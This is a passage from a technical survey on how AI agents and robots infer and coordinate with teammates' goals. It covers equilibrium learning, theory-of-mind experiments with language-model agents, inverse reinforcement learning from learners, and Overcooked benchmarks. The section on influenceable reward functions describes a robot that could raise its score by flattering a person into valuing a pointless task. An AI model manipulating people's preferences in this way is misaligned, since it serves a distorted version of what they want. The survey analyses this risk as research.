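4. Record what the other player does over the next s rounds. If the frequencies differ from the hypothesis by more than a set tolerance, return to step 1. Otherwise keep the hypothesis.

If s is large enough and the tolerance small enough, the players will be close to an equilibrium of the underlying game in almost every round, whatever the game. They don't need to know anything about each other's payoffs.

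Suppose both drivers keep taking the north side because each thinks the other usually goes south. Both hypotheses will eventually fail their tests. The tests start at random times, so one driver will probably finish testing first. If that driver then picks the hypothesis that the other usually goes north, it will move south. Both drivers' hypotheses are then correct, so both can keep them.

The method works even when players keep adapting to each other because they never accept a hypothesis permanently. Norman (2012) applies it to economic policy in *Learning Within Rational-Expectations Equilibrium* and explains that longer tests make errors much rarer. Players are then likely to change their hypotheses when someone's is wrong and unlikely to change them when everyone's is right, so everyone is right nearly all the time.

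Young considers the random choice of a new hypothesis crucial. The survey reports a 2006 theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell that no set of rules is certain to lead to equilibrium in every game if the rules use only the last s rounds and ignore the other players' payoffs. The theorem doesn't cover hypothesis testing, because players also remember a hypothesis they drew at random. But random search is slow. With many possible actions, a player might need to discard a huge number of hypotheses, each after a long test, which would take far longer than a rescue.

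### Letting programs reason about themselves

Leike and colleagues address the grain-of-truth problem by constructing a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. The players cannot simply simulate each other, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

Their solution uses an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can query it about whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability above a given value. This could create a paradox, because a program could query which of its two outputs is more likely and then give the other, making any definite answer false. The oracle therefore answers at random, with equal probability for each answer. The program then gives each output half the time, so neither is more likely and the random answer is correct.

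The set contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can follow. This includes every ordinary computable strategy and the best responses to suitable beliefs about the set, so Bayesian players have a grain of truth about each other, meaning that each gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that the 2016 paper had not fully proved its solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They complete the argument by proving that Bayesian players from this set come close to equilibrium in any known, computable repeated game. Players who don't know the game can also come close to equilibrium by using *Thompson sampling*, which means drawing one hypothesis at random according to their belief, acting on it for a while,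 then drawing again. This makes them explore more than ordinary Bayesian players would.

The result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because each relies on an assumption that doesn't hold here. Nachbar's argument assumes that every random strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions the random strategy takes reasonably often. The oracle allows strategies with no such counterpart. Foster and Young's argument requires that payoffs can be any real number, whereas here there are only countably many games and strategies. The oracle's random answers can also give two options exactly the same value, which Foster and Young's players could almost never achieve.

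Nobody can build the oracle exactly. A computer can approximate it ever more closely, but nobody can tell how close the approximation is. All players must also consult the same oracle, which picks one consistent set of mutual predictions for them. This seems to serve as the shared convention that Goyal and Janssen said was necessary. The work shows that consistent mutual prediction is possible, but gives a team no practical way to achieve it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes a related approach, in which idealised agents predict their own actions along with everyone else's and so reach consistent predictions without a highest order of theory of mind.

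*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) applies the older theory to language models. Kang argues that these models don't reliably choose the best action given their beliefs, and behave more as if they sampled one hypothesis about the other player and responded to it. Kang proves that such agents still come close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games, even if each has to learn its own payoffs from noisy experience.

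However, Kang assumes the grain of truth and excludes games such as matching pennies, so the theorem does not cover the hardest parts of the problem. Kang also tested a small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five repeated games and reports that the results match the theory. Agents that predicted only the next move could settle on an equilibrium of the single-round game, while those that inferred a whole strategy could also sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. In each game, both players used the same model and method, which probably helped them predict each other.

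### An experiment with matched and mismatched orders

Mu and colleagues tested what happens when agents with fixed orders of theory of mind interact. In their simplest task, two agents choose between A and B for 15 rounds. They get 5 points each when they choose differently and nothing when they choose the same, so the highest score is 75. This is the same coordination problem as in the narrow road example. The payoffs are shared and known, so each agent knows what the other wants.

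Every agent ran on the language model LLaMA-3.3-70B, with a setting that made its answers nearly deterministic. An order-1 agent, for example, first asked the model what an order-0 partner would do and then for the best reply. Agents saw only their partner's last choice in one version, and how often the partner had chosen each option in another. All games started from a failed round, because agents that began with a lucky success would usually have kept succeeding. Mu and colleagues also used a narrow grid, where one agent must step away from its own goal to let the other pass, and a kitchen based on *Overcooked*. The table shows averages over 30 runs.

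| Pair | Points, last choice seen | Points, totals seen | Steps in the grid (limit 30) | Steps in the kitchen (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 and order 1 | 75 | 75 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| Order 1 and order 2 | 75 | 75 | 7.1 | 48.9 |
| Two order 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| Two order 1 | 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| Two order 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| Two adaptive, follow-the-leader | 0 | 0 | 27.2 | 51.2 |
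| Two adaptive, Hedge | 68.2 | 64.3 | 8.6 | 50.5 |

The fixed-order results are what the drivers' reasoning predicts. Agents one order apart succeeded every time in the choice game, and two order-1 agents never did. Some of the other mismatched pairs scored a few points when they could see the totals. They kept switching together until the totals were nearly equal, and then the small remaining randomness in the model's answers occasionally made them choose differently.

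The adaptive agent tries to work out whether its partner is order 0, 1 or 2. It predicts the partner's next action under each of these three hypotheses and, after every round, records which predictions were wrong. With *follow-the-leader*, it acts on the hypothesis with the fewest errors so far. With *Hedge*, it multiplies a hypothesis's weight by about 0.37 for each error and picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to the weights.

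Both versions worked well with fixed partners. Follow-the-leader scored 75 with order-0 and order-2 partners and 70 with order-1 partners, which means it needed one failed round to learn. In the kitchen, the agent couldn't learn anything about its partner's order until both headed for the pot. An order-0 partner then tried to enter the same space, while an order-1 partner waited.

Two follow-the-leader agents never scored a point in the choice game. Suppose both have just chosen A, and both settle ties by picking the lowest order:

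| Round | Hypothesis each agent follows | What it expects the other to do | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 0 | Switch to B | Stay with A | Both choose A |
| 2 | Order 1 | Stay with A | Switch to B | Both choose B |
| 3 | Order 0 | Switch to A | Stay with B | Both choose B |
| 4 | Order 1 | Stay with B | Switch to A | Both choose A |

After the first round, both conclude that the partner is order 1, since it stayed. Both therefore switch, which makes an order-1 partner look less likely. All three hypotheses now have one error each, so the agents return to order 0 and the cycle repeats. Each agent's conclusion is reasonable given what it has seen, but acting on it makes it wrong. A different rule for ties wouldn't help if both agents used it, because identical agents that see the same history and never choose at random will always act the same way, and here they fail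 whenever they do.

Hedge breaks this symmetry. In the first round, all three hypotheses have equal weight. Two predict that the partner will switch and one predicts that it will stay, so each agent stays with probability 2/3 and switches with probability 1/3. The chance that exactly one of them switches is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 44%. If they fail, they adjust the weights and draw again. Once they succeed, all three hypotheses predict that the partner will keep its choice, so both agents keep theirs from then on.

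Calculating the chances for later rounds in the same way gives an average of about 1.3 failures before the first success. That implies a score of about 68.6, close to the 68.2 that Mu and colleagues measured. The randomness lowers the score only slightly with fixed partners, where Hedge scored between 70 and 73.3.

A stronger model than LLaMA-3.3-70B, which is now old, would probably produce the same zeros in this role, because the failure comes from the fixed sequence of questions and the rule for choosing a hypothesis. It occurs even if the model answers every question correctly. A stronger model that was free to plan for itself might notice the pattern and choose at random, or do something else to break it.

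Real tasks often have differences that separate the partners without deliberate randomness. Two follow-the-leader agents did about as well as two Hedge agents in the kitchen, probably because they had more actions to choose from and chose less exactly. Mu and colleagues also tried the choice game with three options, of which any two different ones scored, and with more randomness in the model's answers. Mismatched pairs that saw only the last choice then scored between 40.5 and 66 points. One matched pairing, order 1 with order 2, averaged 46.5, slightly below the 50 expected from guessing. Because the number of options and the randomness changed together, it's unclear from this test which of them made matched orders less important.

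A medic and an explorer are less likely to get stuck like this because they have different jobs. If they meet in a narrow doorway, they could agree that whoever is heading to a victim goes first, and neither would need to work out how many levels deep the other is thinking.

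## Partners who learn, teach or are influenced

Inferring a teammate's reward function assumes that the teammate has one. This assumption is safe when the teammate knows what they want but is still learning how to get it, less safe when they act partly to inform the observer, and least safe when the observer's behaviour changes what they want.

### Learning from someone who is still improving

Suppose an explorer who is new to rescue work repeatedly chooses between helping the medic and searching. The explorer helps in 10 of 20 early choices and 18 of 20 later ones. If an analyst pools the recordings, the explorer helps in 28 of 40 choices, or 70%, which under a softmax rule with β = 10 implies that helping is worth 0.085 more than searching. The later choices alone imply a gap of 0.22. The pooled estimate is too low because the early choices mostly reflect inexperience.

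Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, argue that a learner's early choices are useful. A learner who makes mistakes and corrects them shows what to avoid as well as what to do. In their example, Bob watches Alice learn a traditional Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather. Bob speaks no Japanese, so he has to work out the aim of the game from how Alice's play improves.

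Their method assumes that the learner improves in a particular way. Starting from a policy π₁, the learner works out the value Q of taking each action and then continuing with π₁. (This value includes a small bonus for varied behaviour.) The learner then adopts a new policy that favours the better actions:

π₂(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

An observer who knows both policies can reverse this step. The logarithm of π₂ reveals Q, apart from a constant for each state. Q combines the immediate reward with everything the learner expected to earn later under π₁, so the observer has to remove the later part. This gives

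r(s, a) = (1/β) × [ln π₂(a | s) + γ × E D(s′)]

where D(s′) measures how much the learner's behaviour changed in the next state s′, and E averages over the possible next states. The result equals the true reward function up to potential shaping. A single improvement is enough, provided that the observer knows both policies exactly, as well as β, the discount γ and where each action leads.

Jacq and colleagues first tested this in a small grid world. The learner scored −19.7 when moving at random and 0.72 after improving its policy once. From those two policies, the observer recovered a reward function, trained on it and scored 5.68, the maximum possible.

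In a harder version, the observer saw only 1,000 moves from each stage of learning. It also assumed a β of about 1.4, although the learners in the first two rows of the table used about 3.3.

| How the learner improved | Stages observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the method assumes | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| By a related planning method | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| By trial and error (Q-learning) | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
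| By random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer also did better than the learner in three of four tasks with simulated robots, scoring between 1.40 and 1.54 on a scale where 0 is the learner's first observed performance and 1 is its last. The comparison favours the observer, because the learner had stopped early and the observer went on to practise for two million steps, but the recovered rewards must still have been roughly right.

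In the fourth task, which used a hopping robot, the observer scored −0.99, far below the learner's starting point. The robot often falls over early in training, and Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer wrongly inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding. A medic could make the same error about a beginner who keeps getting stuck in one place.

Later methods differ mainly in what the observer has to know about the learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) assumes the observer has the parameters of the learner's policy at each stage, which nobody can measure in a person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only recorded actions as data, but assumes the observer knows how fast the learner learns.

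*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) is closer to the medic's problem because it adapts the Bayesian update. The observer simulates a learner for each candidate reward function and updates each learner after every episode. An early mistake then counts little against a reward function if a beginner with that reward function would have made it too.

All these methods assume the learner's rewards stay fixed while their behaviour improves. The explorer who went from helping 10 times in 20 to helping 18 times may have learned how evacuations work, but may also have started to care more about them.

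### Assuming only that the partner has little to regret

An observer often doesn't know how a partner learns. The observer can still assume that the partner learns well enough to have little *regret*, which is a weaker assumption than a specific learning rule. Regret is the difference between what someone earned and what they would have earned by always choosing the single option that was best in hindsight.

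Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, use this to infer how much advertisers value a click on their adverts. Over T rounds, a bidder with value v makes bids b₁ to b_T. The bidder's average regret is at most ε if, for every fixed alternative bid b′,

(1/T) Σ U_t(b_t, v) ≥ (1/T) Σ U_t(b′, v) − ε

Here U_t is the bidder's payoff in round t, given what everyone else did. The observer can see the bids and calculate the outcomes of alternative bids, so only v and ε are unknown. The observer keeps every value of v for which the inequality holds with a small ε.

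The same calculation works for the explorer. Suppose searching is always worth 0.4 to the explorer, while helping is worth an unknown amount v if the medic is there and nothing otherwise. The explorer helps in seven of ten choices, and the medic is there in six of those seven. The explorer searches in the other three, and the medic is there in two of them.

The explorer earned 6v + 1.2 in total. Always helping would have earned 8v, and always searching 4. If the explorer has no regret, v must be between 0.467 and 0.6. If the explorer may have an average regret of up to 0.02 per choice, the range widens to 0.433–0.7. The medic learns only a range for v, but doesn't have to assume anything about what the explorer expected or how the explorer learned.

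Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine advertising accounts on the search engine Bing that changed their bids often. For each advert, they picked the value per click that gave the smallest regret relative to the payoff. By this estimate, advertisers typically bid about 60% of what a click was worth to them. In a typical account, about 30% of the adverts had almost no regret. The rest had relative regrets spread fairly evenly up to 40%, which Nekipelov and colleagues interpret as a sign that the advertisers were still learning how to bid.

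Since nobody knew the advertisers' true values, one way to test the approach is to see how well it predicts bids. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) found that methods based on low regret predicted bids on the same kind of data better than methods that assume equilibrium. Predictions improved further when the methods allowed for bidders who also care about being visible. Part of what looked like imperfect learning was therefore probably due to leaving visibility out of the assumed reward function.

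*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that, in general, an observer who assumes only that a learner has low regret can find out which action the learner prefers in each state, but nothing about how the other actions compare. The proof uses a learner who always chooses the same action. This learner has no regret whether that action is the only good one or all actions are equally good.

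The medic could narrow down v only because the value of searching was known and the medic's occasional absence made helping a better choice at some times than at others. In the auctions, changes in competition and money provide this variation.

If the learner chooses by softmax and its reward estimates gradually become accurate, the observer can recover the whole reward function, up to a constant, from how often the learner takes each action. The observer's error comes partly from its estimate of the learner's beliefs and partly from the learner's own errors about the true rewards. Both shrink over time if the learner improves quickly enough.

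The inequality also holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, which is a bigger problem in teams than in auctions. The assumption is reasonable for one advertiser among many. But if the explorer had helped every time, the medic would probably have waited more often, and always helping would then have earned more than 8v. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* uses a stricter version that replays the whole episode so that the surroundings can respond. To use it for a team, an observer would have to know how the medic would have responded.

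### Partners who want to be understood

A teammate who knows that someone is trying to learn their preferences may behave differently to help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter θ that represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and watches what the person does.

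The robot's task is to earn reward for the person. If it learns that someone wants coffee, it should bring them coffee rather than start wanting coffee itself. The robot's mistakes reduce the person's reward, so the person has a reason to teach it even if the game has no separate goal for teaching.

In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

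Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Making two staples is worth 1.02, and making one of each item is worth 1.00. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own choice is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's output is worth 4.1 more.

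In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. If the robot assumes that the person is working for immediate reward, it can infer only that θ is below 0.5 from two staples, and would infer that θ is exactly 0.5 from one of each. If it assumes that the person is teaching, it can infer that θ is below 0.45 from two staples, and between 0.45 and 0.55 from one of each. The demonstration is more informative because the person chose it with the robot's inferences in mind.

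Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning from a demonstration on a grid, with 500 random reward functions for each number of rewarded features. A person who ignored the robot's need to learn went straight to the best spot and stayed there. A person who was teaching also visited other good areas, which earned less reward during the demonstration. The robot used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in both cases. It inferred the rewards more accurately and earned more after the teaching demonstrations.

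The robot in that simulation did not interpret its partner's behaviour as teaching. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solves larger games. In these games, the person teaches, the robot interprets the behaviour as teaching, and the person gets more reward as a result.

### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

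Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and must work out from a person's route whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, an ordinary person takes either route equally often, but a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

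Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden and sees someone use the pavement. If it expects ordinary behaviour, it becomes two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden. If it expects teaching, it becomes certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was just walking, that conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports. Mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person is a milder error, because the robot's conclusion is right but too weak.

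They proved that this holds in every game where the two partners share the same payoff. From best to worst, the combinations are:

1. The person teaches and the robot expects teaching.
2. The person teaches and the robot expects ordinary behaviour.
3. The person behaves ordinarily and the robot expects that.
4. The person behaves ordinarily and the robot expects teaching.

The proof compares each neighbouring pair in turn. The first is at least as good as the second because the robot responds as well as possible to a teacher. The second is at least as good as the third because teaching, by definition, does not make things worse for a robot that expects ordinary behaviour. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the robot responds as well as possible to an ordinary person.

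Milli and Dragan then used recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment. Each person moved through a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so the robot had eight possible reward functions to choose from. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their demonstration, and they also received the learner's points. These participants tended to visit several safe colours and sometimes looped over safe tiles.

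As the theorem predicts, the robot did worst when it assumed people were teaching and they weren't. More surprisingly, this assumption didn't help even when people were trying to teach. The robot that took their behaviour literally was slightly more accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant.

One reason is that people who try to teach don't all do it as the model assumes. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the ordinary model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%. It was still more accurate than the literal robot, so the mixture explains only part of the result.

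A more accurate model of the participants did not help either. A model that predicts behaviour better can still be worse at inferring goals. For example, it may be better at predicting actions that only one goal could produce, which would reveal the goal under any reasonable model, but worse at predicting ambiguous actions.

It therefore seems safer for the medic to read the explorer's actions literally unless there is good evidence that the explorer is teaching. The explorer can teach effectively even if the medic doesn't realise it.

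### When the robot changes the person

In all these cases, the person has a preference before the robot arrives. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) summarises several years of experiments in which people also changed in response to the robot.

*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) models how a person adapts to a robot when they carry a table together and can turn it clockwise or anticlockwise. If they disagree about the direction, the person switches to the robot's choice at the next step with a probability called the person's *adaptability*. In the model, the person judges what the robot is doing from only the last few steps, because people don't have time to consider the whole history during a fast task.

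The robot doesn't know how adaptable the person is, so it keeps a belief about this and updates it by insisting on its own plan and observing whether the person gives way. Suppose the robot considers two types of people, one that gives way 10% of the time and one that gives way 70% of the time, and considers them equally likely at first. If the person holds out twice, the odds are (0.9/0.3)², or 9 to 1, that they are the stubborn type, and the robot gives way. If the person switches to the robot's plan, the robot continues with it.

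In another experiment, people controlled a robot arm with a joystick. In one example, the user wants the arm to fetch the left bottle, but the robot rates the right one as a better first choice. The robot first moves straight ahead, which is compatible with going to either bottle, and checks whether the user keeps pushing left.

The experiment compared three versions of the robot:

- A robot that always helped with what the user wanted performed worst.
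- A robot that estimated the user's adaptability performed better, because many users adapted to it, and they trusted it about as much as the first.
- A robot that always went for its own choice performed best, but users trusted it less.

Performance here means reaching the goal that the robot considers better, so the third robot gets the highest score by definition. The experiment shows that many people will go along with a robot without losing trust in it, but whether they were better off depends on whether the robot was right about the bottles.

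Nikolaidis and colleagues say that a large number of users adapted, but give no proportion in the summary. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, list 69 participants for the 2016 table-carrying study and 170 for a 2017 study of the wider framework. These samples are large for the field, as the same review includes studies with one, two or seven participants.

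A user who stops pushing left may have changed their mind about the bottles or simply given in. Much of the research on co-adaptation doesn't need to separate the two. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation as concurrent change in the partners' behaviour or mental models, which covers both cases. Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx likewise look for recurring patterns of behaviour in a simulated search-and-rescue task in *Becoming Team Members* (2021).

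Nikolaidis and colleagues model a person whose reward function changes. After each of the robot's actions, the person's reward parameters move towards the robot's with some probability. A robot that plans with this model sometimes fails deliberately so that the person can see that an approach doesn't work. The model accurately captured how people's behaviour changed in a table-clearing task. But people may only have learned a better way to get what they already wanted, so the result isn't strong evidence that the robot changed their preferences.

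### Whose preferences should count

If a robot can change what a person wants, the robot needs to know which version of the person to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to study this. The person's reward parameters θ become part of what changes at each step, so the model specifies

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

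the probability of each new state and each new set of preferences after action a. There may now be a different reward function at every step, and someone has to choose which to use.

Suppose a robot medic works ten shifts with an explorer and decides what they both do. At first, the explorer values a shift of searching at 2, a shift of evacuating at 1, and a shift of standing by the door at 0. After three shifts of evacuating, the explorer would discover that they like it and value each further shift at 3. The robot could also spend two shifts flattering the explorer for guarding the door, after which the explorer would value each shift there at 4.

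| Plan for the ten shifts | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by preferences at the time | Scored by final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Evacuate | 10 | 24 | 30 |
| Stand by the door | 0 | 32 | 40 |

If the explorer's initial preferences count, the robot chooses searching. This protects the explorer from flattery, but it also means the explorer never has the chance to start liking evacuations. Even if the explorer came to like them while working with someone else, the robot would keep planning for the initial preferences.

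If the robot is scored by the explorer's preferences at the time, it chooses to stand by the door, because it can raise its score by making the explorer easier to please. Scoring by final preferences makes this worse, since the explorer's later approval also counts for the two shifts when standing there was worth nothing. Most people would probably consider evacuating a reasonable plan and standing by the door an unreasonable one, but none of the three rules ranks evacuating first.

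A robot that looked only one shift ahead would choose searching every time, since the benefits of influence take longer than one shift to appear. Carroll and colleagues found that a short planning horizon helps only partly, because a machine with a short horizon can still change people by accident, and many useful tasks need long plans. They compared eight ways of deciding what the machine should aim for and concluded that each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the machine too cautious.

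Another option is to use the preferences the explorer would have developed without the robot. This makes sense for a film recommender, because people can choose films by themselves. It is harder to apply to a task that requires a partner, because without the robot the explorer would have had another partner, who would also have influenced them.

### Whether preferences are found or made

A partner whose choices change may have stable preferences that are hidden by inexperience, mistakes and the need to coordinate. Alternatively, the partner may be forming some of their preferences during the interaction.

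*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* describes someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. It treats this person as finding out what they like, and holds that a recommender should infer their true preferences. Another view is that watching thrillers helped to create the taste, and the viewing record would be the same in either case.

Assuming stable preferences is most justified when something outside the interaction fixes the reward, such as an advertiser's profit per click or the points in an experiment. The assumption is also useful because it can be tested. If the explorer's weights are stable, they should predict what the explorer does with a different partner. The assumption also gives a clear meaning to the complaint that a robot led someone away from what they wanted.

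The idea that people form preferences during a task is most plausible for details nobody has thought about beforehand. Someone carrying a table with a robot may have no opinion about which way to turn it until the robot starts turning. In that case, there would be no original preference for the robot to infer, and whatever it inferred would partly reflect its own first move.

Behaviour alone can't settle the dispute, because a changing preference can always be rewritten as a fixed one that depends on the past. The explorer could have had a single, stable reward function all along, in which evacuating is worth 1 before the third shift and 3 afterwards. But adding up the rewards from that function gives the totals in the table's middle column, so a robot that used it would still choose flattery. Someone who believes in stable preferences therefore needs a further reason to say that the explorer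 doesn't really want to guard the door.

It may help to ask which preferences are stable enough for the task. An explorer's concern for victims probably won't change during one morning, but their preferred order of rooms might change after a few minutes with a confident partner. An experimenter could measure the explorer's choices before the two work together, then again afterwards, both alone and with a new partner. If the explorer returns to their old choices, they were probably just going along with the first partner. If the new choices persist, the explorer may have learned something about the task or acquired a new preference. Asking the explorer would help, but their preferences may already have changed by then.

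## Whether knowing a teammate's goal improves the teamwork

When the medic has correctly worked out what the explorer wants, the team gains only if the medic then acts differently, and in time.

Suppose the medic is waiting beside a victim who is ready to leave, while someone in the next room needs treatment. Waiting is worth 0.510 to the medic if the explorer comes and nothing otherwise. Treating the other victim is worth 0.9 × 0.19, or 0.171, either way. The medic should therefore wait if the chance that the explorer will come is above about 34%. Better inference that raises the estimate from 60% to 90% doesn't change the decision, because the medic would wait at 60% too. At 60%, knowing for certain would be worth 0.4 × 0.171, or about 0.068, because the medic would treat the other victim instead of waiting in the 40% of cases where the explorer isn't coming. Waiting regardless is worth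 0.306, so even perfect knowledge of the explorer's plans would add less than a quarter to that.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

An agent can predict its teammates correctly and still fail to adapt to them, as when a medic knows that nobody is coming but keeps waiting. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call the ability to predict others *literal theory of mind* and the ability to adapt to them *functional theory of mind*. They measure the first by the share of correct predictions and the second by regret, which is the reward that the best response to this particular partner would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. They also calculate the regret the agent would have had if it had always made the best response to its own predictions. Any regret beyond that comes from not using the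 predictions.

In the simplest test, a language model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same choice. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so choosing at random gives a regret of about 1 per round.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had used them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
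| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

LLaMA-2 70B predicted its opponent's choices almost perfectly but still played as if it were choosing at random. Mixtral also predicted well but played poorly in a cooperative game in which two players do well only by choosing the same option, although each prefers a different one. It predicted 97.3% of its partner's choices but had a regret of 2.06 per round. Acting on its predictions would have reduced that to 0.22. Riemer and colleagues then told another model, LLaMA-3 70B, what its partner was about to do. Its regret in the cooperative game was still 1.34, compared with 0.21 for a simple program that had to learn the payoffs by trial and error.

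By contrast, DeepSeek's model, which had learned to reason at length before answering, responded well to opponents it predicted badly. It was less reliable against partners that reacted to its moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, its regret against such a partner was 4.79 per round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program.

All four language models are old, and much stronger newer ones may well beat an opponent that always plays rock. The results still show that a high score on questions about other people's beliefs doesn't guarantee good teamwork. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists this "knowing-doing gap" among the criticisms of current tests. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing whether an agent anticipates its partner and recovers from misunderstandings over time.

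### A kitchen as the standard test

Most experiments on this question study *zero-shot coordination*, in which an agent works with a partner it has never trained with. This is difficult because agents that practise only with copies of themselves develop private conventions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob a letter, from which he has to guess the number. Bob scores 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. One pair may use A, B, C and D for the numbers in order, while another swaps B and C. Each pair scores 1 per round, but if they exchange Bobs, each new pair misreads two of the four numbers and averages 0.

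The usual test is Overcooked-AI, a research version of the video game Overcooked. In its basic form, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. They have 400 steps to deliver as many soups as they can. In one kitchen, Cramped Room, the cooks get in each other's way. In another, Forced Coordination, a counter separates them, so one has to pass ingredients to the other.

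The test has two weaknesses. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700 papers have used Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, and that almost all of them vary only the partners. The agents work in the kitchens where they trained, which they may know far better than a new colleague would. The score can also be high without much coordination. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that a trained agent could complete most of the task alone, which hid any improvement by its human partner.

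### An early experiment with people

*Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (Lim, Tio and Ong, 2020) tested goal inference with human partners in a similar kitchen. The basic agent ignored what its partner was doing and chose a sub-task by softmax, weighing the sub-task's value against the number of steps needed to reach it. The other agent used Bayes' rule to infer its partner's sub-task from the partner's last action. If both were after the same sub-task and the partner was closer, the agent chose a different one.

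The 111 participants played in five kitchens for 500 steps each, without talking. Of these, 27 played with the basic agent, 28 with the agent that inferred goals, and the rest formed 28 human pairs. A dish earned 150 points, minus one for each step since the order appeared.

Teams with the inferring agent scored about 122 points more per kitchen than teams with the basic one (95% confidence interval 70 to 174). For comparison, pairs of basic agents averaged about 490 points. Human pairs scored highest. The inferring agent's advantage was largest in kitchens with long walks between sub-tasks, where going for the same onion as a teammate wastes the most time. In simulated teams of up to four agents, each additional agent that inferred goals helped more when others on the team also inferred them.

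This is good evidence that taking account of a human partner helps, but weaker evidence for Bayesian inference, because the basic agent ignored its partner. Lim and colleagues did not test an agent that left every sub-task to whoever was closest, which might have gained much of the same advantage.

### Knowing when to interrupt a plan

Language-model agents in these kitchens usually choose a skill, such as chopping meat or washing plates, that takes several steps. An agent that reconsiders only when its skill ends may keep walking to the sink after its partner has started washing up. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues try to fix this in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (August 2026) with BayesBeliefAgent, which uses its belief about the partner to decide when to interrupt its current skill.

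The agent uses only evidence from since the partner last finished a skill, or from the last ten steps if that period is shorter. The starting probability of each skill comes from how often the partner has completed it so far, with one added to every count. For the likelihood, the agent uses the probability that its own movement controller would choose the partner's action if it were carrying out that skill.

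Before updating its beliefs, the agent checks how likely the partner's latest action is under the skill it currently considers most probable. If the likelihood is below 0.04, it registers a contradiction. Suppose the agent assigns a 90% probability to chopping and 10% to washing plates, and the partner then moves in a way that has a 2% chance under chopping and a 60% chance under washing. The agent registers a contradiction because 2% is below the threshold. A check after the update would miss this, because washing would then be the most probable skill, at 77%, and the move is likely under washing.

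A contradiction alone isn't enough to interrupt the current skill, because it may come from a slip or a detour. The agent replans only if these conditions also hold:

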